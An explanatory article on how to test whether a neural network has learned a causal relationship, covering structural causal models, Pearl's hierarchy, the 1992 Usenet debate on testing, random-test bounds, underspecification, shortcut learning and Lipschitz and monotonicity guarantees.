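# Testing whether a neural network has learned a causal relationship: smoothness, invariance and other checks beyond test accuracy

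## What does it mean for a network to have learned a causal relationship?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Its makers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on examples that were not used in the fitting. Accuracy does not show whether the network has learned the relationship that produces the right answers in the world or some other regularity that happened to accompany it in the data. Statisticians and computer scientists have devised further checks, including bounds on how fast the output can change, comparisons across places and times, experiments on the inputs, and inspection of the internal arithmetic. People use the phrase "has learned the relationship" for at least three different claims, and what a check can establish depends on which one they mean.

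### Networks, training and testing

A simple network passes a list of input numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs. Each unit has its own weight for each input. It multiplies the inputs by these weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers. Once the weights are fixed, a network of any size is a function that gives one output for each input.

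Training means choosing the weights. The computer starts from arbitrary values, compares the output on each training example with the correct answer, and measures the error, often as the squared difference. The gradient of the error is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. The computer moves every weight a little against its slope and repeats. Suppose a network computes w·x with a single weight w, and its only training example is x = 2 with the answer 6. At w = 1, the output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8, which changes the output to 3.6 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. Many such steps lead to w = 3, where the network fits the example perfectly. The true rule could still be x + 4, which also gives 6 when x = 2.

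In held-out testing, engineers set some examples aside and score the finished network on them, to guard against a network that has merely stored its training examples. This compares the network's output with that of the target function, the true rule from inputs to outputs that the designers want it to learn, at a finite number of inputs, called test points. If the test examples are a random draw from the same source as future examples, a good score is good evidence of a low error rate on those future examples.

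### Causes and interventions

Nothing so far involves causes. A barometer predicts storms without causing them. When the air pressure drops, the mercury in the barometer falls and a storm follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits this example to a 1969 work by Jeffrey. It is a standard case of a spurious correlation, because pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the reading.

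A structural causal model puts this into equations. It is a set of variables, each given by a function of its direct causes and a noise term, where the noise stands for everything outside the model. (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the full definition, which also includes a probability distribution over the noise.) For the barometer, with pressures in hectopascals and invented numbers, the model might be:

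- A, the air pressure, is 970 on one day in ten and 1020 on the other nine.
- R, the reading, equals A. The barometer has no error.
- S, the storm, occurs if A + U is below 990, where the noise U is equally likely to take any value between −30 and 30.

Each line describes a mechanism, a process by which causes produce an effect, as a function of those causes and noise. The lines have a direction. Pressure sets the reading, so solving the line for pressure does not give a way to change the pressure.

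The direction matters once somebody intervenes. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents this in the model by replacing the equation for that variable and leaving the others unchanged. If someone holds the barometer's needle at 970, "R equals 970" replaces "R equals A". The equation for the storm does not contain R, so the intervention does not affect the weather. The setting must not depend on the air pressure, though. An experimenter who sets the needle to match the air pressure will still find that low readings and storms go together, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests setting the dial with a randomizing device.

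The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels, and the little model has a different number for each.

Association, the level of seeing, covers questions such as how likely a storm is on a day when the barometer reads 970. On such days the pressure is 970 and a storm occurs if U is below 20. That covers 50 of the 60 units of U's range, so the probability of a storm is 5/6.

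At the level of intervention, or doing, we ask how likely a storm is if someone sets the needle to 970. The needle then no longer indicates the pressure, so the answer is the storm rate over all days. The model never produces a storm at a pressure of 1020, so this rate is the share of low-pressure days, one tenth, times the chance of a storm on those days, 5/6, which gives 1/12. Pearl writes P(S | R = 970) for the probability of a storm when we see the needle at 970, and P(S | do(R = 970)) for the probability when we set it there.

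Counterfactuals concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Suppose the barometer read 970 yesterday and a storm came. Would it have come if the pressure had been 1000? Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, break this kind of calculation into three steps. The first step uses what happened to narrow down the noise: a storm at 970 means that U was below 20. The second sets A to 1000. The third works out the result. A storm at 1000 needs U below −10, which covers 20 of the remaining 50 units, so the probability is 2/5. If we knew nothing about the day, setting the pressure to 1000 would give a storm with probability 1/3. The answer for yesterday is higher only because we know a storm came. No experiment can measure the 2/5 directly, because nobody can repeat yesterday at a different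 pressure. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* makes the same point about drug trials: nobody can re-run the same patients without the drug.

Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, which is training on inputs paired with correct answers, at the level of association. They also prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to neural networks of any size. Wang, Richardson and Robins note in *Causal Inference* (2025) that causal conclusions require assumptions that prediction does not. A network can forecast storms very well from barometer readings, but the reading is what machine learning researchers call a spurious feature, an input that predicts the outcome in the data but does not cause it.

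### Three claims in one phrase

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations about what networks learn in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. This confusion arises partly because someone who says a network "has learned the relationship" may mean any of the following.

- Agreement: the network's output matches the target function on all relevant inputs, including those that nobody has tested.
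- Dependence: the output depends on the causes of the outcome and not on spurious features.
- Correspondence: the computation inside the network corresponds to the mechanism.

The three claims need different evidence. A limit on how steeply the output can change (a Lipschitz constant) is relevant to agreement at inputs between the test points. Experiments on the inputs test dependence, and evidence about correspondence requires some access to the network's internals. The distinction matters because, for any two of these claims, one can be true while the other is false.

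A network can satisfy agreement without satisfying dependence. In the barometer model, the target function is the chance of a storm at pressure A, which is (1020 − A)/60 for any pressure between 960 and 1020. A network that receives both the pressure and the barometer reading R could compute (1020 − R)/60 instead. As long as every relevant input comes from a sound barometer, R equals A and the network is right on all of them, including those at untried pressures. Agreement therefore holds, but dependence fails because the forecast uses only the reading.

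If a day with a stuck needle counts as relevant, a network that relies on the reading no longer agrees with the target function on all relevant inputs. A network that matched the target function at every combination of pressure and reading could not depend on the reading, because its output at a fixed pressure would have to stay the same wherever the needle stood. A network can therefore match the target function on the relevant inputs and still depend on the reading only if some combinations have been left out as irrelevant. Much of the practical difficulty comes from such omissions, because the combinations that would expose a spurious feature are often missing from the data.

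A network can also learn the wrong effect for a real cause. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that predicts body mass index from inputs such as calorie intake and miles run per week, both of which are causes. If the training data come only from fit, very active runners who eat a lot, the network may learn that a higher calorie intake goes with a lower body mass index, and it will be wrong about people who eat a lot and do not run. If these were its only two inputs, the network would depend only on causes but have the effect of calorie intake reversed. The example also includes the number of dogs a person owns, and whether that counts as a cause depends on the other inputs. Dog owners may walk more and so weigh less, but once miles run or walked are an input, the number of dogs should not change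 the prediction.

Correspondence is easiest to see in a mechanism with intermediate steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causal Models* uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level is the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected and zero otherwise, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame if it is on the grill, from raw (0) through rare and medium to well done (3). A network could amount to a table with one row for each of the 32 combinations of the four inputs. It would give the right answer every time and depend only on the causes, so agreement and dependence would both hold, but nothing inside it would stand for the flame. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame while the knob is on high, one can set the flame unit to 1 in a network that has one and read off that the meat will be rare, but the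 table has no flame value to set. Li and colleagues make the same point about a tic-tac-toe program that predicts every next board from a stored list of move sequences. They find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

Correspondence is also possible without the other two, at least on a generous reading. Suppose the grill network has a unit for each step, in the right order, but its final weight is halved. It then outputs rare for meat that is medium, even though every step is present. Or suppose the weights are unchanged, but an added term slightly raises the output whenever the cook wears an apron, because cooks in aprons liked a high flame in the training data. The chain from knob to meat is intact, but the output also depends on a spurious feature. A stricter reader could reply that neither network corresponds to the mechanism, because correspondence should require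 that every step match in its numbers and that nothing else feed the output. Correspondence would then imply dependence and agreement, but this is a very demanding standard. Li and colleagues ask for much less. They require only that some simple function, such as a linear one, map the network's internal activity to the state of the thing modelled.

The grill networks are invented, but trained networks can also compute the same thing in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into themselves, to track whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of a few hidden units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and looked for the smallest group of units that made the network give the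 first sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Accuracy is measured on a finite set of inputs, so the 30 networks might disagree on others. He and colleagues also constructed two networks, a small one with feedback and a simple chain without it, that have exactly the same relation between input and output at a given delay. No number of trials on inputs and outputs at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

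The algebra behind such cases is simple when the network is linear. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two weight matrices, W₁ into the hidden layer and W₂ out of it, so that the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activity but not the output. This freedom let the researchers choose weights that perfectly solve a task about a hierarchy of items, while the hidden activity, plotted item by item, forms the shape of an elephant. They also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, but requiring low error on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. This makes it harder to infer a network's inner workings from steady and accurate outputs.

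To say whether a network's computation corresponds to a mechanism, we also have to choose how finely to describe both. For example, networks can learn addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks with similar designs learn two different procedures for this, called the Clock and the Pizza, and switch sharply from one to the other as their width and other settings change. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both are low-level variants of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Both descriptions can be right, because two procedures can differ in their details and still be the same at a more abstract level.

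### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

Before testing a network, we need to distinguish the causes of its output from the causes of the outcome it is supposed to predict. Every input that changes the output is a cause of the output, but it may not be a cause of the outcome. Kancheti and colleagues give an example with three inputs, of which only the first two cause the true outcome Y. The network's prediction Ŷ is a function of all three, so the third input causes Ŷ but has no effect on Y.

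In the barometer case, the network computes (1020 − R)/60, so changing its input R from 1020 to 970 raises its forecast from 0 to 5/6. This effect on the forecast is real and repeatable, but turning the needle of the actual barometer by the same amount does not affect the weather.

This mistake is easy to make because an input's effect on the network's output is much easier to measure than its effect on the outcome. An experimenter can see and set every input of the network, so, as Kancheti and colleagues note, no hidden common cause can distort the measured effect of an input on the output. Measuring the effect on the outcome requires either an experiment on the world or causal assumptions from elsewhere. The inference fails in the other direction too. The same network ignores air pressure, so changing that input doesn't change the forecast, even though air pressure causes the storms.

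## Why is a perfect score on test data not enough?

In July 1992, members of a Usenet group (a public discussion board from before the web) argued about whether anyone could show that a neural network was reliable. Robert Lambert, who worked on computer vision, thought this would require knowing every possible input, in which case a look-up table of the right answers would be simpler than a network. William Armstrong (1992), in *Re: Correctness of NNs*, replied that such a table is often impossible. A grid of 32 by 32 black-and-white pixels can show 2^1024 different images, about 10^308, which is too many to store an answer for each.

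Armstrong then considered a look-up table that contains only the right answers to the test cases. The table gets a perfect score on the test but is wrong for other inputs. Held-out testing prevents this trick, but the example shows that a perfect score alone does not limit the outputs at other inputs. Any limit has to come from something else, such as how the testers chose the test cases or how much the output can change between neighbouring inputs.

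### Armstrong's three-unit network

In August, Armstrong (1992), in *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, gave an example with one input, two hidden units and one output unit. For an input x, the hidden units compute

h₁ = 1/(1 + e^(40x − 10)) and h₂ = 1/(1 + e^(30 − 40x)),

and the output unit combines them into f(x) = 40(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

Each fraction forms a smooth step. The first falls from 1 to 0 around x = 1/4, and the second rises from 0 to 1 around x = 3/4. To the left of both steps, and to the right of both, one fraction is close to 1 and the other is close to 0, so subtracting 1 from their sum leaves almost nothing. Between the steps both fractions are close to 0, so the output is close to −40.

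At x = 0, the exponents are −10 and 30, so the fractions are 0.9999546 and about 10^−13, and f(0) ≈ −0.0018. The output is the same at x = 1 and even closer to zero at every other integer. At x = 1/2, both exponents are 10, both fractions are 0.0000454, and the output is about −39.996. Armstrong's specification required an output within 0.002 of zero everywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who tested the network only at integers would always find it within that limit, although its output at x = 1/2 is over 22,000 times farther from zero than at any integer.

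With one input, a finer grid of test points would solve the problem as long as the weights are bounded, because that limits how fast the output can change. With more inputs, the grid becomes too large. Testing L levels of each of d inputs takes L^d tests. Armstrong's example was ten inputs at a thousand levels each, or 1000^10 tests, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion tests per second.

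David DeMers (1992), of the University of California, San Diego, called the example absurd. Armstrong had chosen the weights by hand, and DeMers did not believe that gradient descent would reach them from small starting weights if all the training answers were close to zero. Armstrong had shown only that training would not change these weights. He had defined the correct answers at the integers as the network's own outputs there, so the error was already zero.

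Scott Fahlman (1992) took the danger more seriously but thought it was unlikely to arise. He imagined a training set that is flat except for two raised points next to each other. Two hidden units can fit it with a tall spike between the raised points or with a flat plateau that joins them. Fahlman expected ordinary training to find the plateau. Armstrong asked whether the plateau was only a local minimum, meaning a set of weights with lower error than nearby sets but not the lowest error possible. Fahlman answered that the plateau also fits the points with practically no error, so the training error gives no reason to prefer either shape. The spike is not always wrong. Fahlman gave the example of an aeroplane that has to turn without sudden movements that would snap its wings, for which a smooth curve with a large excursion might be the safe choice.

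Fahlman also suggested two remedies: weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error, and clipping, which limits outputs to the range that occurred in training. Either would repair Armstrong's own network. Its four connection weights are all 40 or −40, so their squares sum to 6,400. Setting every weight to zero would increase the total squared error at the integers by less than 0.00001. A penalty of two billionths of the sum of squares is therefore enough to give the all-zero network the lower total of error and penalty. Clipping would raise the output at one half from −39.996 to −0.0018, which meets the specification.

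Armstrong replied that neither remedy works in general. If only a peak can fit certain training points, enough of those points can outweigh any fixed penalty, and a larger penalty may flatten genuine peaks in regions with few examples. Clipping has no effect on an unwanted output that lies within the normal range. If the correct answers elsewhere went down to −40, the error at one half would not be clipped. Armstrong also believed that finding such errors is NP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. Fahlman answered that a designer who wants some peaks and not others has to tell the network which ones.

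By then the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. DeMers and Fahlman had good reasons to think that training would rarely produce Armstrong's network, and the example does not show that it often does. But DeMers also wrote that nobody can guarantee a safe result without knowing something about the true function, which was Armstrong's point about testing.

### What random tests establish

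Testers can avoid the enormous grid by choosing test inputs at random. If a network fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients in which nobody had a given side effect, and warns that finding no cases does not mean that the drug never causes the side effect. For a network, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.1%, regardless of how many possible inputs there are.

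Suppose the inputs to Armstrong's network are equally likely to take any value between −500 and 500. The output is off by more than 20 only for inputs between 1/4 and 3/4, which is one two-thousandth of the range. A thousand random tests would miss this region 61% of the time. With 6,000 tests, the chance of missing it falls to 5%, in line with the rule.

The limit applies to the overall failure rate, so a network within it could still fail every time in a rare situation. 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss a situation that comes up once in a million inputs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. If only 30 of the 3,000 test images came from a particular hospital, the limit for that hospital is 10%.

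The limit also holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the tests. If an engineer puts Armstrong's network into a machine whose input usually stays near one half, the failure rate rises from one in two thousand to nearly 100%.

### Many networks with the same score

More random tests reduce 3/n, but they can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers on every input of the kind being tested. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data.

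One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, β = 0.2 and D = 10 fit the data, but so do β = 0.6 and D = 2. In the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second only about 1.5%. More accurate counts from the same early weeks would give a better estimate of the growth rate, but they would hardly help to choose between the two forecasts.

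D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's two scores, so the usual test could not have helped anyone choose the copies that did better on pixelated photographs.

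The low average shows that pixelated images are hard, but the spread in scores is the evidence of underspecification. That spread depends a lot on the kind of change. When the researchers altered the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, did better on average under every change they reported. Its scores varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more on images with altered contrast.

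Training many copies of a network and keeping the one that does best on a harder test may not solve the problem, because that copy could be mediocre on new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this using certified robustness, which requires a proof that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between results on two test sets was at least 96.6%. For networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, it was as low as 31.1%.

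The random seed may affect larger models less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in their seeds. The models' predictions moved apart during training, and later moved closer together again only in the larger models. Predictions agreed more for frequent words than for rare ones, though, so these results are least reassuring about unusual inputs.

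### Shortcuts

Sometimes the data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions, studied by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink in a photograph was a good sign of cancer. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network uses a regularity that works on the available data but is not the one its designers intended.

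In this case, training more copies would not help. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. The ink would then carry extra information, and the most accurate network for these photographs would have to use it. Held-out photographs from the same clinics also contain ink, so using it raises the test score too. But the network becomes less reliable when a clinic uses it before any doctor has marked the skin.

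Recent models still score well on some tests for the wrong reasons. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small text-only language model and trained it on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it did better than every leading image-and-text model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have used cues in the wording of the questions and answers. When they gave four leading models questions from six standard image tests without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average.

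This is strong evidence against the tests. It is weaker evidence about how the models answer when they have an image, since they might use it. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined this more directly by replacing the image in each of 40 medical questions with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. If its answers had not depended on the images, it could have scored at most 16.7% after the swap, because it would have repeated its old answers, and those that had been correct were now wrong. GPT-5 therefore did use the images, but not reliably. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may also come from new images that were harder to read. They also found progress between generations of models, even on their stricter tests.

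A model can also find the right answer to a reasoning problem without using the method the problem is meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, they classified 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers as the result of shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. When they told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

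Some of these shortcuts are sound reasoning. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until it found the right product. This proves the answer, because every whole number has only one prime factorization. Ren and colleagues counted it as a shortcut because the model avoided the number theory they wanted to test. Their automatic detector also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound, so false alarms alone could explain a figure as low as 8.2%. It missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had found, which is why Ren and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

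Shortcuts have become less common in most newer models. Ren and colleagues found that the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini. Over four versions of Claude Opus, the share fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2%.

More varied training data can also remove a shortcut. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on prompts that follow abstract rules, in which each token (a word or other symbol) has a role. In some training sets, particular tokens always had the same role, so a model could succeed by learning the tokens and ignoring the rule. When the researchers then reversed the roles, models trained this way with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed, but models with larger vocabularies still gave the right answers.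 More examples with the same 100 tokens in the same roles would have left the shortcut just as useful.

### When observations cannot settle the question

With some questions, even unlimited and varied observations are not enough. Take the barometer again, but suppose that nobody records the air pressure. The data show only whether the reading is low (R = 1) or not (R = 0), and whether there is a storm (S = 1) or not (S = 0). Let V and W be independent noise terms that are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Here are two models of the data:

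- Common cause: R = 1 if V < 0.1, and S = 1 if V < 0.1 and W < 5/6. Here V stands for the unrecorded air pressure.
- Direct cause: R = 1 if V < 0.1, and S = 1 if R = 1 and W < 5/6.

A network with a few threshold units can compute each of these functions. The two models give the same probability to everything an observer could record, but they predict different outcomes when someone sets the reading to low.

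| | Common cause | Direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading and storm | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Low reading, no storm | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| Normal reading, no storm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Chance of a storm if someone sets R to 1 | 1/12 | 5/6 |

In the common-cause model, setting the reading does not affect the weather, so the chance of a storm stays at 1/12. In the direct-cause model, a storm then occurs whenever W is below 5/6. A network that forecasts storms from readings can be perfectly calibrated under either model, and more data on readings and storms cannot show which model is right.

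Xia and colleagues prove that this situation is the normal one. They consider structural causal models whose functions are neural networks and whose noise terms are uniform, like the two above. For any structural causal model whose variables have finitely many possible values, some neural model of this kind matches it exactly on observations, interventions and counterfactuals, so the networks have enough capacity. But for almost every true model, another neural model matches all the observations and gets some interventions wrong. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being exactly one half.

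Conversely, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs models that make the same predictions about interventions but different predictions about what one would observe without them. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) compares how much information is needed to answer observational and interventional questions. In some families of models with n variables, a program of fixed length can answer every observational question, but a program that answers every interventional question must grow in proportion to n². Networks trained only to predict observations may therefore never need to store most of what they would need to predict interventions.

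Causal assumptions can close the gap. If we know that the reading has no effect on the weather, we can rule out the direct-cause model. Xia and colleagues build such knowledge into the structure of their networks and give a procedure for determining whether the data then allow only one answer. However, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with the right causal knowledge can still give wrong answers about interventions if it has the wrong probabilities for what people observe. For example, someone who knows that the barometer doesn't affect the weather still needs to know how often storms occur to predict the chance of a storm after changing the reading.

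Another way to close the gap is to collect data from experiments. Language models already have some access to such data through reports of experiments in their training texts. But even direct training on experimental data may fail. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained language models on data from artificial worlds in which X and Y were negatively correlated although raising X raised Y. The researchers varied the share of experimental data from zero to 100% in six steps and measured how often the models got the direction of the effect right. The score fell from 0.5 with no experimental data to 0.4 when all the data was experimental.

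## What does a Lipschitz bound say about inputs that were never tested?

Random testing can bound a network's failure rate, but not the size of its error at a particular untested input. To bound that error, testers need to know how much the output can change between a tested input and its neighbours. In July 1992, Armstrong suggested calling the output at a new input satisfactory if it differs from the output at a neighbouring input by no more than a set amount. A Lipschitz constant makes this idea precise by limiting the change in output to a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs.

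### Why continuity is not enough

A function f is continuous at an input x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that all inputs within δ of x have outputs within ε of f(x). The δ needed can depend on x. For example, x² is continuous everywhere, but to keep its output within 1 of f(x), we have to stay within about 0.05 of x = 10 and within about 0.0005 of x = 1000. A function is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, a single δ works for all inputs.

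Neither property gives a value for δ, so neither limits the output between test points. For example, A·sin(πx) is uniformly continuous for every A, but it is zero at every integer and equals A at x = 1/2. A uniformly continuous network that outputs zero at every integer could therefore still output a million at x = 1/2.

The Lipschitz constant supplies the missing number. It is the smallest L for which

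|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all inputs x and y.

No straight line through two points on the function's graph is steeper than L. The output therefore stays within ε of its starting value if the input moves by no more than ε/L, whatever the starting input. Some uniformly continuous functions have no such constant. For example, √x rises by 0.01 between x = 0 and x = 0.0001, which is 100 times the change in x, and this ratio grows without limit as the second input approaches zero.

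If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and is zero at every integer, it stays within 1 of zero everywhere, because every input is within half a unit of an integer. In August 1992, Armstrong called a Lipschitz bound much stronger than continuity. A continuous function can fit any finite set of consistent examples and still oscillate arbitrarily fast, so continuity can't explain why networks do well on new inputs.

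Knowing only that a network has a Lipschitz constant does not help much, because a useful guarantee depends on the constant's size. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) point out in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* that their network must have one, because it is a chain of finitely many functions that each have one. The same is true of Armstrong's three-unit network from 1992.

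### The error between test points

Let f be the network and f* the target function, with Lipschitz constants L and L*. Suppose that x is an untested input and p is a test point at distance r from it. Between p and x, the network's output can change by at most L·r, and the correct answer by at most L*·r. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(p)| + |f(p) − f*(p)| + |f*(p) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(p) − f*(p)| + (L + L*)·r.

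The error at an untested input is therefore at most the error at the nearest test point plus (L + L*) times the distance to it. If L = 3, L* = 1, the error at the test point is 0.1 and the distance is 0.05, the error at the untested input is at most 0.3. With a single test point and no other information, this bound can't be improved, because the network's output might rise at the maximum rate L while the correct answer falls at its maximum rate L*.

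L* has to come from knowledge of the target, because examining the network can't establish it. Suppose a network outputs zero for every input, so that L = 0, and the target is 40·sin(πx). The network passes every test at the integers but is off by 40 at x = 1/2, entirely because the target changes between integers. Engineers sometimes know in advance how fast a target can change. For instance, the power of a heating element limits how fast the water in a tank can warm up. The patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* covers the use of Lipschitz constants to bound both a network's outputs and its errors.

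Some targets have no finite L*. If the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary, two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close and still have answers that differ by 1. The inequality then gives no bound on the error near the boundary, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong.

### How many test points a guarantee needs

In the 1992 network, each hidden unit is a smooth step whose steepest slope is 40/4 = 10, and the output unit multiplies this by 40. The two steps are far enough apart that their slopes barely overlap, so L is about 400. The target is zero, so L* = 0.

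With tests only at the integers, the farthest inputs are half a unit from a test point, and the inequality allows an error of about 200 there, five times the actual error at one half. To certify an error of at most 1, every input must be within 1/400 = 0.0025 of a test point. This requires test points 0.005 apart, or 200 per unit. (Such tests would not certify this network, of course. They would find the dip.)

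If there are several inputs and we measure distance by the largest change in any one of them, each test point certifies a small cube around it with sides of 0.005. Filling a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 1 takes 200^10 of these, or about 10^23. No arrangement of the test points needs fewer, because the small cubes have to fill the whole volume. With straight-line distance, a grid needs about 10^28 points, because the cubes must be small enough that their corners are within the certified distance of the centre.

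The number of test points needed depends just as strongly on the constants. This table shows how many points guarantee an error of at most 1 throughout a cube with sides of length 1, if the network is exactly right at every test point.

| L + L* | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 20 | 8,000 | 10^13 |
| 400 | 200 | 8 million | 10^23 |

Checking along a line takes much less computation, because a line has only one dimension. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary sampled the straight lines between pairs of images for a network that distinguishes ships from planes, and they explain that the Lipschitz constant determines how fine the sampling has to be. Of the lines between two test images that the network had correctly classified as ships, 11% included points that it did not classify as a ship. A network can therefore classify two images correctly and still change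 its answer between them, though the change is not necessarily an error, since a blend of two ships may not look like a ship.

### The 1992 debate

Armstrong suggested that people who buy neural networks should insist on Lipschitz conditions. Stefan Rueger replied that functions with a Lipschitz constant are continuous, so a theorem of Cybenko's already covers them. The theorem is that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

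Thomas Breuel objected that this isn't enough. A network that approximates the target may exist, but the number of training examples needed to find it is provably too large in many cases. Training needs many examples for the same geometric reason that testing does. Suppose some input is at least r away from every training example. One possible target could have a peak of height L*·r there and another a dip of the same depth, while both agree on all the examples. The examples can't distinguish the two targets, so any training method will be wrong by L*·r or more at that input for at least one of them.

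This argument concerns the worst case. Networks have learned to classify images with thousands of pixels from far fewer examples than a grid would need, so the target functions in such tasks must have more structure than a Lipschitz constant describes. But a safety guarantee has to cover the worst case unless someone can specify that structure.

Armstrong called Breuel's objection an excellent point and wrote that, with sparse test data, the Lipschitz constant would have to be infinitesimally small to give a useful guarantee. The counts above roughly support this. With ten inputs, going from a thousand tests to a million only raises the largest permissible L + L* from 4 to 8. Armstrong also expected any bound computed from a network's weights to be uselessly large. He did not want to give up on Lipschitz bounds yet, but thought their prospects looked bleak.

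The only alternative he could see was monotonicity. A function is monotone in an input if its output never falls, or never rises, as that input increases. Suppose that the outputs of the network and the target never fall as any input increases, and that the two functions agree at two opposite corners of a box, where every input is at its lowest and where every input is at its highest. Inside the box, both functions must lie between their values at these corners, so the network's error cannot exceed the difference between those two values. Checking the corners takes two tests, no matter how many inputs the network has.

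In the 1992 example, the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 are equal, so a network whose output never decreases between these points would have to be constant there and would meet the specification. Armstrong concluded that forcing a network to be monotonic rules out wild values, because the outputs at the test points bound all the others. But the guarantee can be weak. If the correct answer rises from 0 to 100 across the box, the error could still be almost 100 after two tests, and lowering that maximum takes more tests.

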